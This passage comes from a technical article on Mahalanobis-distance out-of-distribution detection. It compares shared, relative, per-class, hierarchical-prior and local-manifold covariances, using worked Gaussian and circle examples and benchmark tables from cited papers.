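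Large separations did not reliably produce good detection either. A BEiTv2 transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet had larger values of $S_i$ than one fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, but its FPR95 was no better. A large average gap is not enough if the scores of individual inputs vary widely. The models also differed in how much they depended on class means. In CLIP models, OOD inputs lay far from the training data as a whole, regardless of class, which suits the total covariance. Other models relied heavily on the directions that separate classes.

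Janiak and colleagues also compared the plain and relative distances on 22 models. On 15 of the models, the relative distance had the lower FPR95 averaged over five OOD datasets. The table shows the number of models on which each distance did better for each dataset.

| OOD dataset | Type | Relative better | Plain better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | near | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| SSB-hard | near | 5 | 17 | 0 |
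| OpenImage-O | far | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| iNaturalist | far | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Textures | far | 12 | 10 | 0 |

The two near-OOD datasets gave opposite results, so similarity to the training data does not by itself determine which distance is better. Both distances did poorly on SSB-hard, where most models had an FPR95 between 75% and 88%. On the far-OOD datasets, each distance did better for about half of the models.

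Some of the largest differences occurred in models without final training on ImageNet's own 1,000 classes. Subtraction lowered the average FPR95 from 56.5% to 36.7% for the EVA-02 transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k, and from 53.2% to 39.8% for the vision transformer trained on the same data. But for DINOv2, which learned its features without labels, subtraction raised FPR95 from 33.8% to 41.4%, and the relative distance was worse on all five OOD datasets.

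## The case for a separate covariance for each class

The plain and relative distances both use one covariance matrix to describe the variation within every class, which biases them when some classes are more spread out than others. Estimating a separate covariance for each class removes this bias, but the detector then has to compare distances measured on different scales and estimate far more parameters from the same data.

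### A tight class and a wide class

Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes lie in the plane. The tight class has mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in every direction, and the wide class has mean (20, 0) and variance 9. The shared covariance has variance 5 in every direction. To accept 95% of ID inputs, the detector needs a threshold of about 8.3 on the squared distance, so it accepts every point within a radius of about 6.4 around either mean.

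That circle is too large for the tight class. An OOD input at (−5, 0) is five standard deviations from the tight mean, and only about one in 270,000 members of the class lies that far out. Its score is 25/5 = 5, so the detector accepts it. The same circle is too small for the wide class. A member at (20, 6.5) is only 2.2 standard deviations from the class mean, but it scores 42.25/5 = 8.45, so the detector rejects it, along with about a tenth of the class.

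With separate covariances, the OOD input scores 25 and the member of the wide class scores 4.7. A threshold of 6.0 accepts 95% of each class and classifies both points correctly.

### The log-determinant term

In both classes, about a tenth of the members lie beyond a squared distance of 4.7, but the wide class's density at that distance is only a ninth of the tight class's. The nearest class by raw distance is therefore not always the one with the highest density. The full Gaussian score corrects for this with the log-determinant:

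$$s(z) = \min_c\left[(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c) + \log|\Sigma_c|\right].$$

Up to a constant, this is −2 times the log of the highest class density at the point. If the classes differ in size, the bracket also includes $-2\log\pi_c$, where $\pi_c$ is the share of inputs in class $c$.

In the example, the log-determinant is 0 for the tight class and $\log 81 \approx 4.4$ for the wide one. The table compares three scores, each at the threshold that accepts 95% of all ID inputs.

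| Score | Radius accepted, tight / wide | Members rejected, tight / wide | Total area accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared covariance | 6.4 / 6.4 | 0% / 10% | 260 |
| Class covariances, no log-determinant | 2.4 / 7.3 | 5% / 5% | 188 |
| Class covariances with log-determinant | 3.0 / 6.6 | 1% / 9% | 165 |

The score with the log-determinant accepts the smallest area that still contains 95% of ID inputs, so it is the best choice if OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere. But it rejects almost as many members of the wide class as the shared covariance does, because covering the edge of that class takes a lot of area. Someone who needs the detector to treat all classes alike might prefer to leave out the log-determinant.

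Omitting the log-determinant term causes little trouble in this example because the classes are far apart, but the problem is more serious in high dimension. Suppose one class has variance 1 in each of 768 directions and another has variance 1.1. A typical member of the tight class has a squared distance of 768 from its own class and $(768+\delta^2)/1.1$ from the wide class, where $\delta$ is the distance between the two means. The second is smaller whenever $\delta$ is below 8.8. The wide class then counts as the nearest one for typical members of the tight class, and the tight class's covariance no longer affects their scores. The log-determinant adds $768\log 1.1 \approx 73$ to the wide class's score, which restores the right order for every $\delta$.

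Goswami, Liu and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *FeCAM*, a paper on continual learning, where a classifier has to learn new classes over time. They trained a network on some of the classes, froze it, and then fitted a covariance to each class, without including the determinant. The newly added classes had much larger variances, so the distances were not comparable. They therefore rescaled each class covariance so that its diagonal entries all equalled 1. The table gives the average accuracy in percent when the remaining classes arrived in five steps.

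| Covariance | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| One for all classes | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| One per class, not rescaled | 62.8 | 67.3 |
| One per class, rescaled | 70.9 | 78.3 |

Separate covariances beat a common one only after the correction. However, these results are for classification, and the same correction would not suit an OOD detector. In the two-class example, it would turn both covariances into the identity matrix, so the detector would again draw circles of equal size around the tight class and the wide class.

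The log-determinant also depends on a good covariance estimate. If a class has no more samples than dimensions, the estimated determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. With Gaussian data in 768 dimensions, the estimated log-determinant is on average about 293 too low for a class with 1,300 samples and about 517 too low for a class with 900. Sampling error also creates a gap of about 3,400 between the average squared distances of these two classes, and the difference between their log-determinant errors offsets only about 220 of it.

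### Detectors that use the full density

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, fitted a mean and covariance to each class and scored inputs by their density under the whole mixture. This density sums the contributions of all classes, each with its covariance determinant, instead of keeping only the largest. They also trained the network with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. Without such a constraint, they argue, a network may map OOD inputs to the same region as ID inputs, and then no covariance could separate them.

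The Wide ResNet that Mukhoti and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 97.9% on SVHN, averaged over 25 training runs, and 91.3% on CIFAR-100. An ordinary network scored by the entropy of its softmax probabilities had 94.4% and 89.4%. On ImageNet-O, a ResNet-50 with the Gaussian densities reached 59.4%, compared with 50.7% for softmax entropy. These results show that class covariances can work well in a suitably trained network, but not that a shared covariance would have done worse, because Mukhoti and colleagues did not test one on the same embeddings.

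Class covariances are easier to justify when there are few dimensions. *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (2026) uses the full score, with regularised covariances, on laser scans of streets and other scenes. It describes each point of a scan by 14 geometric measurements, so each class covariance has only 105 free parameters.

### Drawing the class covariances from a common prior

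Linderman and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) treat the class covariances as random draws from a common distribution, which pulls them towards a common covariance. They estimate this distribution from the data of all classes, then use each class's own data to adjust its covariance.

The common distribution, or prior, is an inverse Wishart, a standard distribution over covariance matrices. Its mean is the shared covariance $\Sigma_W$. A single number $\nu_0$, which must exceed $d+1$, sets how closely the class covariances cluster around that mean. Write $\hat\Sigma_c$ for the covariance estimated from class $c$ alone. Combining the prior with the class's own data gives a posterior whose mean is, apart from a small term for the position of the class mean,

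$$\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_c \mid \text{data}] \approx w_c\,\Sigma_W + (1-w_c)\,\hat\Sigma_c, \qquad w_c = \frac{\nu_0-d-1}{\nu_0-d-1+N_c}.$$

The quantity $\nu_0-d-1$ acts like a number of imaginary samples with covariance $\Sigma_W$. The weight $w_c$ approaches 1 as $\nu_0$ grows without limit, and 0 as $\nu_0$ falls towards $d+1$. For a given $\nu_0$, the shared covariance has more weight in the estimates for classes with fewer samples.

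For example, with 20 samples per class in two dimensions, $\nu_0 = 16$ corresponds to 13 imaginary samples, so the shared covariance gets a weight of $13/33 \approx 0.39$. If the tight and wide classes above had sample variances of exactly 1 and 9, their posterior variances would be about 2.6 and 7.4. With $\nu_0 = 4$, the weight is only $1/21 \approx 0.05$, and the posterior variances would be about 1.2 and 8.8.

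Linderman and colleagues recommend starting with $\nu_0$ near the average class size. With 1,300 samples per class and 768 dimensions, the same formula then gives the shared covariance a weight of 0.29. The class estimate alone can underestimate the variance by a factor of almost 19 in its worst direction. If the class really has the shared covariance, the prior limits this error to a factor of about three.

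From this starting point, the method adjusts $\nu_0$ by expectation-maximisation. It alternates between two steps:

1. Compute what the data imply about each class covariance under the current prior.
2. Change the prior's parameters to make the training embeddings more probable.

About ten rounds are usually enough. The fit requires no OOD images, unlike choosing $\alpha$ in *MahaVar* or the layer weights in the 2018 method.

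The whole model is a Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model that always reserves some probability for a class it has not yet seen. Its score, with high values meaning ID, is

$$\tilde C(z) = \log \sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{N_c}{N}\,\frac{p(z\mid\text{class } c)}{p(z\mid\text{unseen class})}.$$

The model computes the density for a known class by averaging over the covariances that are plausible given the data. The result is a multivariate Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, especially for small classes. Its density includes the determinant of the scale matrix, so tight and wide classes are comparable.

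### How the model relates to the relative distance

Linderman and colleagues prove that if all classes share a covariance and are large and equally sized, this score, $\tilde C$, is close to −½ times the relative Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. The gap is at most slightly more than $\log C$, or about 6.9 for 1,000 classes, and arises because the mixture sums over all classes while the relative distance uses only the nearest one. The density of an unseen class replaces the background Gaussian that Ren and colleagues fitted to all the data.

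The proof assumes that the total covariance is much larger than the shared covariance in every direction. That can't hold with ten classes in 512 dimensions, since the two covariances are equal in at least 503 directions. The scores agree on the CIFAR datasets for a simpler reason. The prior covariance of the class means in those experiments was the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$, so an embedding from an unseen class has covariance $\Sigma_B+\Sigma_W$, which is the total covariance that the relative distance uses. The AUROCs of the two scores on these datasets differ by at most 0.01 points.

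The relative distance is a good baseline for judging separate covariances because it corresponds to the same model with all class covariances forced to be equal.

### Full, diagonal and coupled diagonal versions

Linderman and colleagues found that the full version, with a complete covariance matrix for each class, could still overfit, and they tested two simpler versions.

The diagonal version keeps only the variance of each class along each axis. This loses less information than it would with the raw embeddings, because the method first rotates and rescales the embeddings so that the total covariance is the identity matrix and the shared covariance is diagonal. The correlations within classes then average to zero across classes, so the diagonal version ignores only how each class's correlations differ from that average. Each axis also has its own prior strength, so the class variances can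 differ widely along one axis and hardly at all along another.

The coupled diagonal version adds a scale factor for each class. In ImageNet embeddings, a class with above-average variance along one axis tends to have above-average variance along most others. The scale factor raises or lowers all of a class's prior variances together, so evidence of high variance along some axes also increases the expected variance along the rest.

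The table gives the number of covariance parameters for 1,000 classes in 768 dimensions.

| Version | Growth with $C$ classes and $d$ dimensions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shared covariance | $d^2$ | 295,296 |
| Diagonal | $Cd$ | 768,000 |
| Coupled diagonal | $Cd$ | 769,000 |
| Full | $Cd^2$ | 295,296,000 |

The covariances in the full version take up about 1.2 GB at four bytes per parameter. Scoring also takes more computation. With a shared covariance, the detector whitens an input once and then computes 1,000 Euclidean distances, which takes about 1.4 million multiplications. With 1,000 full covariances, it has to whiten the input separately for each class, which takes about 590 million multiplications.

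### Tests on synthetic data

The simulations used ten classes in two dimensions, with 20 training points per class. Linderman and colleagues drew the class covariances from the prior and varied $\nu_0$. When $\nu_0$ was low, the classes differed greatly in size, shape and orientation, and the hierarchical models detected OOD points considerably better than the relative distance did. The full version had the largest advantage. The advantage shrank as $\nu_0$ rose and the covariances became more alike. The version with a shared covariance performed like the relative distance throughout.

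With $\nu_0 = 4$, a relative distance that used each class's own covariance without any prior did well only when classes had enough samples. The hierarchical models did much better with few samples per class, and their lead narrowed as the classes grew. Separate covariances therefore helped in this setting, but with small classes they helped only when combined with the prior.

The simulation favours the full version because the training data came from the same model that the detector fits, and even the OOD points came from that model's distribution for unseen classes. The low number of dimensions also helps. Twenty points in the plane provide 40 measurements for the three parameters of a class covariance, or about 13 per parameter, while an ImageNet class in 768 dimensions provides only about 3.4 per parameter.

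### Results on OpenOOD

The results on real embeddings were mixed. The next table gives AUROC in percent for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. The CIFAR embeddings come from a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet embeddings from a vision transformer.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.36 / 91.80 | 80.33 / 78.88 | 75.80 / 86.30 |
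| Plain distance, shared covariance | 85.41 / 90.15 | 58.86 / 69.29 | 78.97 / 92.57 |
| Relative distance | 89.83 / 92.42 | 80.17 / 82.97 | 80.03 / 92.59 |
| Hierarchical, shared covariance | 89.83 / 92.42 | 80.17 / 82.98 | 79.28 / 92.70 |
| Hierarchical, full | 90.63 / 93.50 | 79.22 / 81.20 | 70.66 / 86.31 |
| Hierarchical, diagonal | 89.14 / 90.86 | 79.22 / 82.88 | 80.60 / 90.85 |
| Hierarchical, coupled diagonal | 88.30 / 90.70 | 78.05 / 79.29 | 80.98 / 90.72 |

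On CIFAR-10, the full version scored highest on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. It beat the relative distance by 0.8 points on near-OOD inputs and 1.1 points on far-OOD inputs. Results varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between three training runs, so the gain is small but probably real for this network. However, part of the far-OOD gain may not come from separate covariances. The hierarchical model with a shared covariance reached 93.19% without the initial rotation and rescaling, only 0.3 points below the full version.

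On CIFAR-100, no version with separate covariances beat the relative distance on near-OOD inputs. The full version did better on the handwritten digits in MNIST (82.1% against 79.7%), but worse on SVHN (81.2% against 85.1%) and on the scenes in Places365 (78.8% against 83.4%).

On ImageNet, the full version scored more than nine points below the relative distance on near-OOD inputs and six on far-OOD inputs. The gap was about ten points on iNaturalist but 1.4 on Textures. The coupled diagonal version had the best near-OOD result, about one point above the relative distance, but was almost two points worse on far-OOD inputs.

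The near-OOD gain on ImageNet comes almost entirely from SSB-hard, where the coupled diagonal version reached 74.5% and the relative distance 72.8%. On NINCO, the two differed by 0.2 points. The gain also depends on the rotation and rescaling. On the original embeddings, the coupled diagonal version scored 79.5% for near-OOD inputs, slightly below the relative distance. Only one network was tested on ImageNet, so a difference of this size is weak evidence for separate covariances.

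All three versions with separate covariances also classified ImageNet images less accurately (76.5% to 76.8%) than the version with a shared covariance (80.4%). Lower accuracy need not matter for detection. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the mixture that best fits the density of the embeddings is generally not the one that best predicts classes. Their system uses the softmax layer for classification and the Gaussians only to detect OOD inputs.

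### Performance as the number of dimensions grows

Linderman and colleagues suspected that the full version failed on ImageNet because of the size of the embeddings. To test this, they kept only the leading principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and gradually increased their number to 768. The full version's OOD detection stopped improving at about 128 dimensions. The two diagonal versions did considerably better, especially on near-OOD inputs. The diagonal version beat the shared-covariance model on near-OOD inputs at every number of dimensions, but on far-OOD inputs only when there were few dimensions.

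The parameter counts fit this pattern. At 128 dimensions, a full class covariance has 8,256 parameters, and 1,300 images supply about 20 measurements per parameter. CIFAR-10, where the full version did best, has almost the same ratio, with 5,000 images per class in 512 dimensions. Adding dimensions to the ImageNet embeddings gives the full version more information but fewer measurements per parameter. The diagonal versions have about 1,300 measurements per variance regardless of the number of dimensions.

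The ratio of data to parameters cannot be the whole explanation, though. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class in 512 dimensions, about two measurements per parameter. That is fewer than ImageNet has, yet the full version lost only one point on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100. The two benchmarks also use different networks and numbers of classes, and either could explain the different result.

The claim that the hierarchical approach is most useful when classes have few samples held in two dimensions, but on OpenOOD the full version succeeded only on the dataset with the most images per class. The form of the prior may be part of the reason. Linderman and colleagues suspect that a single $\nu_0$ is too crude for hundreds of dimensions, because it sets the same weight for directions in which classes differ a lot and those in which they hardly differ. The diagonal versions both drop the correlations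 and allow a separate prior strength for each axis, so the experiments do not show which change made them better. As a possible compromise, the paper proposes building each class covariance from a few correlated directions plus a diagonal, but it does not test this.

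## The case for local covariance when the data lie on a curved manifold

Even a perfectly estimated class covariance describes an ellipsoid, but the class may have a different shape. If its embeddings follow a curved surface, any ellipsoid that covers them also covers empty space, and OOD inputs in that space look normal. A small enough piece of a smooth surface is nearly flat, so a covariance fitted to a neighbourhood can follow the surface.

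### Manifolds, tangent spaces and curvature

The dimension $k$ of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. The Earth's surface is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, because latitude and longitude specify any point on it. Singer and Coifman (2007), in *Non Linear Independent Component Analysis with Diffusion Maps*, give the example of photographs of one object taken from different camera positions and under different lighting. Each photograph may have a million pixels, but the photographs differ only in camera position and lighting, which a few numbers can describe.

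The tangent space at a point is the flat space of dimension $k$ that touches the manifold there. For a circle, it is the tangent line. Curvature measures how quickly the manifold bends away from its tangent space. A circle of radius $R$ has curvature $\kappa = 1/R$, and at a small distance $t$ from the point of contact, the gap between the circle and the tangent line is about $\kappa t^2/2$. For a circle of radius 1, the gap is about 0.005 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.02 at a distance of 0.2.

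Some evidence suggests that embeddings have few dimensions locally. Ahmadian and colleagues used 50 neighbours of each point to estimate the local dimension of 768-dimensional embeddings from DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. The average was far below 768 on four datasets. This is evidence of low dimension but not of curvature, since data on a flat plane would give the same result.

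### Ten arcs of a circle

Suppose training points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, which is divided into ten equal arcs, one per class. Each arc extends $\pi/10 \approx 0.314$ radians to either side of its middle. The test point lies 0.05 inside the circle, at the middle of an arc. The circle has no thickness, so the point is out-of-distribution.

The table gives the test point's squared distance under each covariance, using the nearest class when the data are divided into classes. In the last row, the neighbourhood extends 0.2 radians to either side of the test point, and the distance is from the test point to the neighbourhood's mean.

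| Covariance | Variance along / across the curve | Test point | Range for ID points | ID points scoring lower than the test point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 0% |
| Shared | 0.0162 / 0.0162 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 5.9 | 9% |
| Class | 0.0323 / 0.00021 | 5.3 | 0.8 to 7.9 | 91% |
| Neighbourhood | 0.0132 / 0.000035 | 53 | 0.8 to 8.0 | 100% |

In every row, the ID points that the covariance describes have an average squared distance of 2, the number of dimensions, so the test point's squared distances can be compared directly across rows.

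Under the total covariance, the squared distance is twice the squared radius. Every circle point scores 2, the test point scores $2 \times 0.95^2 \approx 1.8$, and the empty centre scores 0. Every point inside the circle ranks as more normal than all the training data, so the AUROC for such points is 0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The shared covariance fails because the arcs point in different directions. Each arc has about 150 times as much variance along the curve as across it, but arcs at the top of the circle run horizontally while those at the side run vertically. Averaging the covariances of all ten arcs gives the same variance in every direction. Across the curve, this shared variance is 76 times the true value. More data would not help, because the average is exact and has no sampling error to reduce.

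The relative Mahalanobis distance does not solve the problem either. It gives the test point a score of −1.7, while points on the circle score from −2.0 to 3.9, and about 80% of them look more anomalous than the test point.

The class covariance keeps the orientation, but an arc of this length is noticeably curved. Its ends lie 0.049 below its middle, measured along the radius through the middle, so the ellipse has to be thick enough to cover them. The class mean lies 0.016 inside the circle, where there are no data, yet a point there would score 0. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID points is about 6.3, so the detector would still accept the test point.

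In the smaller neighbourhood, the ends lie only 0.020 below the middle, and the variance across the curve is a sixth of the class's. The test point now scores far above any point on the circle.

Ahmadian and colleagues measure both the spread and the distance from the nearest training point instead of the mean. This lowers the test point's score from 53 to 31. Their diagonal matrix gives the same score at the rightmost point of the circle, where the curve is parallel to a coordinate axis. An eighth of a turn around the circle from there, the same displacement scores only 0.38.

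A detector can also work without a covariance here. With 1,000 training points, neighbouring points are 0.006 apart, so Euclidean distance alone is enough to detect a test point 0.05 from the nearest one. Ahmadian and colleagues give the same caveat about their own illustration of a curve. A local covariance has an advantage when the training points are far apart compared with the displacement to be detected, but close enough that a nearly flat patch contains several of them.

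### How the local variances depend on curvature

Take an arc of radius $R$ and half-angle $\theta$, with points at angles $\varphi$ spread evenly between $-\theta$ and $\theta$. A point's coordinate along the tangent is $R\sin\varphi \approx R\varphi$. Because $\varphi^2$ averages $\theta^2/3$, the variance along the curve is

$$\lambda_{\text{along}} \approx \frac{R^2\theta^2}{3}.$$

The coordinate across the curve is $R\cos\varphi \approx R(1-\varphi^2/2)$, so its variance is $R^2/4$ times the variance of $\varphi^2$. Since $\varphi^4$ averages $\theta^4/5$,

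$$\lambda_{\text{across}} \approx \frac{R^2}{4}\left(\frac{\theta^4}{5}-\frac{\theta^4}{9}\right) = \frac{R^2\theta^4}{45}.$$

Halving the neighbourhood divides the variance along the curve by 4 and the variance across it by 16, so the patch becomes flatter as it shrinks. The ratio of the variance across the curve to the variance along it is $\theta^2/15$.

The variances scale with the same powers of $r$ in higher dimensions. Little, Maggioni and Rosasco (2012), in *Multiscale Geometric Methods for Data Sets I*, derive them for a $k$-dimensional surface within a ball of radius $r$. The variance is $r^2/(k+2)$ in every direction along the surface, while the variance perpendicular to it is proportional to $r^4$ and to the squared curvature. For a sphere of radius 1, the perpendicular variance is $k r^4/((k+2)^2(k+4))$, which reduces to the circle's $r^4/45$ when $k=1$.

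The derivation also gives the score of a test point at depth $\delta$ inside the circle. The neighbourhood mean lies $R\theta^2/6$ inside, so

$$D^2 \approx 45\left(\frac{\delta}{R\theta^2}-\frac16\right)^2.$$

For small neighbourhoods, halving $\theta$ multiplies the score by about 16. A point at depth $R\theta^2/6$ coincides with the mean and scores 0. With six classes instead of ten, the test point would be close to the mean and score only 0.02. A class covariance therefore follows a curved manifold only if the labels happen to divide it into short enough pieces.

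### Choosing the size of the neighbourhood

Real data scatter around a manifold, so the smallest neighbourhood is not always best, as it would be if the points lay exactly on a circle. Suppose there are 1,000 training points and each coordinate has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.01$, which adds $\sigma^2 = 0.0001$ to the variance in every direction. The last column of the table gives the standard error of the estimated variance across the curve. It uses the formula for Gaussian data, which overstates the error somewhat in the largest neighbourhoods.

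| Half-angle | Training points | Variance across, from curvature | Test point's squared distance | Error of the estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 0.0000001 | 24.6 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 0.000002 | 22.9 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 64 | 0.000035 | 13.9 | 18% |
| 0.314 (one class) | 100 | 0.00021 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 191 | 0.0027 | 0.03 | 10% |

The score now levels off near 25, because the test point is five noise standard deviations from the circle. Shrinking the neighbourhood's half-angle below 0.1 barely changes the score and leaves fewer points for estimating the covariance. Once the neighbourhood is no wider than the noise, the orientation of the estimated covariance is mostly random. At a half-angle of 0.01, the neighbourhood contains about three points, and the variance is 0.00013 along the curve and 0.0001 across it.

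Kaslovsky and Meyer (2011), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, worked out this trade-off for tangent spaces estimated by local principal component analysis. That method takes the $n$ points nearest to a given point, computes their covariance matrix and uses the $k$ eigenvectors with the most variance as the tangent space. Let $P$ and $\hat P$ be the projections onto the true and estimated tangent spaces. The size of their difference, $\|P-\hat P\|_F$, grows with the angles between the two spaces. Without the factors that depend on the chosen probability, the bound for a neighbourhood of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions is

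$$\|P-\hat P\|_F \le \frac{2\sqrt2}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{K r^3+\sigma\sqrt{k(d-k)}\left(\sigma+\frac{r}{\sqrt{k+2}}+\frac{\mathcal K^{1/2} r^2}{(k+2)\sqrt{2(k+4)}}\right)}{\frac{r^2}{k+2}-\frac{\mathcal K r^4}{2(k+2)^2(k+4)}-\sigma^2\left(\sqrt k+\sqrt{d-k}\right)}.$$

$K$ and $\mathcal K$ measure curvature, and for a circle of radius 1 they equal 1 and 2. The denominator is then $r^2/3 - r^4/45 - 2\sigma^2$, which is the variance along the curve minus the variance from curvature, minus a noise term. The denominator becomes small or negative because of noise when the neighbourhood is too small, and because of curvature when it is too large. At intermediate sizes, additional points reduce the bound through the factor $1/\sqrt n$.

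For the noisy circle with 1,000 points, this expression is smallest at a radius of about 0.15 and changes little between 0.1 and 0.2. The table suggests a similar size, although it reports detection rather than the tangent's angle.

If noise and curvature are both large, no neighbourhood works. Kaslovsky and Meyer call this limit a geometric uncertainty principle:

$$\mathcal K\sigma^2 < \frac{k+4}{2\left(\sqrt k+\sqrt{d-k}\right)}.$$

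For a circle in the plane, $\sigma$ must be below 0.79 times the radius. If the same circle lies in 768 dimensions with noise in all of them, the limit falls to 0.21 times the radius. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it omits finite-sample terms.

They tested the theory on a three-dimensional manifold in 20 dimensions, using 1.25 million simulated points. On a flat manifold with noise, the error of the estimated tangent space fell steadily as the neighbourhood grew. On a curved manifold without noise, the error rose until the estimate contained a direction perpendicular to the surface. With both noise and curvature, the error was lowest at an intermediate neighbourhood size.

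Calculating the recommended radius requires the manifold's dimension. In a second test, on four-dimensional manifolds in ten-dimensional space, wrong values for the noise or the curvature changed the radius only a little, but wrong values for the dimension, ranging from 1 to 7, sometimes produced a radius close to the size of the entire manifold.

The dimension is hard to estimate on curved data. *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* (2019) describes how strong curvature raises local estimates towards the dimension of the surrounding space. Some manifolds curve so sharply that tiny transformations of an input turn the tangent space by almost 90 degrees. Few neighbourhoods on such a manifold would be flat and also contain many data points.

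Little and colleagues find the manifold's dimension from how local variances change with the neighbourhood's radius $r$. Variances along the manifold grow like $r^2$ and those from curvature like $r^4$, while noise variances stay roughly constant. *LatentGandr* (2026) applies this method to the latent spaces of generative models, which contain the vectors from which the models produce their outputs.

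The method can work with few points. Little and colleagues placed 1,000 points on a nine-dimensional sphere of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, with noise of 0.1 in each coordinate. The noise moved a typical point by about the sphere's radius. At intermediate scales, nine eigenvalues of the local covariance were still clearly larger than the rest. A tenth grew slowly because of curvature, and the other 90 were close to the noise variance.

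They prove that, if the noise is small compared with the scale of the curvature, a number of neighbours proportional to $k\log k$ is enough to estimate the tangent space. For $k = 10$, $k\log k$ is about 23, and the number does not grow with the dimension of the embedding. Because of the rank limit, a covariance estimated from 23 neighbours in 768 dimensions still has no inverse. The neighbours are enough to estimate the directions along the surface, but not the variance in each of the hundreds of directions across it, on which the Mahalanobis distance depends most. A detector could estimate the tangent space locally and use one noise variance for all the remaining directions, but only if the noise is similar in all of them.

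High dimension also makes neighbours harder to find. In $d$ dimensions, noise adds about $2\sigma^2 d$ to the squared distance between two points. If the circle lay in 768 dimensions with noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.01$ in each, two noisy samples of the same point on the circle would be about 0.39 apart. A ball meant to include points within 0.2 along the circle would need a radius of about 0.44.

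### The local Mahalanobis distance in manifold learning

Researchers in manifold learning, who try to recover the few variables behind high-dimensional data, have used local covariances in a Mahalanobis distance since before neural-network detectors existed. They wanted to measure distances between the hidden variables.

The linear case needs only a global covariance. Suppose uncorrelated hidden variables $x$ with unit variance produce the observations $z = Ax$, where $A$ is an unknown matrix. The covariance of $z$ is then $AA^\top$, and the Mahalanobis distance between two observations equals the Euclidean distance between their hidden variables. *Mahalanonbis Distance Informed by Clustering* (Lahav, Talmon and Kluger, 2017) demonstrated this with points from a square mapped linearly into 1,200 dimensions. Distances estimated from 50 samples had a correlation of 0.99 with the true distances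 in the square.

If the mapping $z = f(x)$ is curved, it stretches space differently at each point. Its Jacobian $J$, the matrix of its derivatives, describes the stretching near one point. A small round cloud of hidden values becomes a small ellipsoid of observations with covariance proportional to $JJ^\top$. With $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ for these local covariances at two observations, scaled to equal $JJ^\top$, Singer and Coifman showed that

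$$\|x_1-x_2\|^2 \approx \tfrac12 (z_1-z_2)^\top\left(\Sigma_1^{-1}+\Sigma_2^{-1}\right)(z_1-z_2).$$

The average is more accurate because the leading errors at the two ends cancel. For example, let $z = x^2$ and take hidden values $x$ of 1 and 1.2, whose squared distance is 0.04. The observations $z$ are 1 and 1.44, and the derivatives are 2 and 2.4. Using only the first derivative, the estimated squared distance is 0.048, and using only the second, it is 0.034. The average of the two estimates is 0.041.

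Singer and Coifman tested the idea on 2,000 points in a square, which they distorted into a mushroom shape with cubic functions. To estimate each local covariance, they ran 200 short random simulations from every point and mapped the results into the mushroom. The corrected distances let them recover the square's two coordinates, while standard methods based on Euclidean distance returned mixtures of those coordinates.

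An OOD detector can use this approach only in part. The simulations produced clouds of points that were round in the hidden space, but a detector usually has only the nearest neighbours in the embedding space. If those neighbours are evenly spread in a small ball, their variance is the same in every direction along the surface, however the mapping stretched it. Their covariance then shows how the surface is oriented but not how it was stretched. Malik, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting Dots*, describe finding the right neighbourhoods without such simulations as a big challenge about which little is known.

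The two uses also require opposite treatment of directions perpendicular to the surface. The local covariance of a thin manifold has no ordinary inverse, so Lahav and colleagues use the pseudo-inverse and keep only the directions along the surface. The test point inside the circle would then be at distance 0 from the nearest point on the circle. This is reasonable for comparing two points that both lie on the manifold, but a detector has to measure the displacement that the pseudo-inverse discards.

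Malik and colleagues found that keeping too few directions generally makes the estimated distance wrong, while keeping too many still gives an accurate estimate if the two points are close together compared with the size of the neighbourhood. They therefore suggest keeping more directions when the dimension is uncertain, but warn that noise contaminates the directions with small variance. A detector needs those directions, so it cannot avoid this problem.

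To handle small neighbourhoods when many coordinates behave alike, Lahav and colleagues propose grouping similar coordinates into clusters and averaging the entries of each principal direction within each cluster. In a simulation with 900 coordinates in 18 clusters, this gave more accurate principal directions than ordinary principal component analysis, especially with few samples. The method would help a detector only if its embedding coordinates also formed clusters.

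### What a global covariance can still detect

The circle is an unfavourable case for a global covariance because the data spread over the whole plane. If the same circle lies in 768 dimensions, again with noise of 0.01 in each, a step of 0.2 out of its plane adds $0.2^2/0.01^2 = 400$ to the squared distance. The increase is the same for all four covariances because they all have a variance of 0.0001 outside the plane. The squared distances of ordinary points have a standard deviation of about 39, so every version of the detector would flag the shifted point.

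A step of 0.2 towards the centre of the circle lowers the squared distance under the total covariance by 0.7 but raises it by about 385 under the covariance of a neighbourhood of half-angle 0.1. A global covariance misses gaps within the linear span of the data (the smallest flat space containing every data point), but it detects departures from that span. Real embeddings vary at least slightly in every direction, so in practice the span means the directions in which they vary substantially.

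The number of dimensions left outside the span depends on how the manifold curves. Little and colleagues show that, to second order, a small patch of a $k$-dimensional surface curves into at most $k(k+1)/2$ directions. A ten-dimensional patch therefore occupies at most 65 of 768 dimensions (its own 10 plus 55 from curvature), which leaves at least 703 in which a global covariance of that patch could detect a departure.

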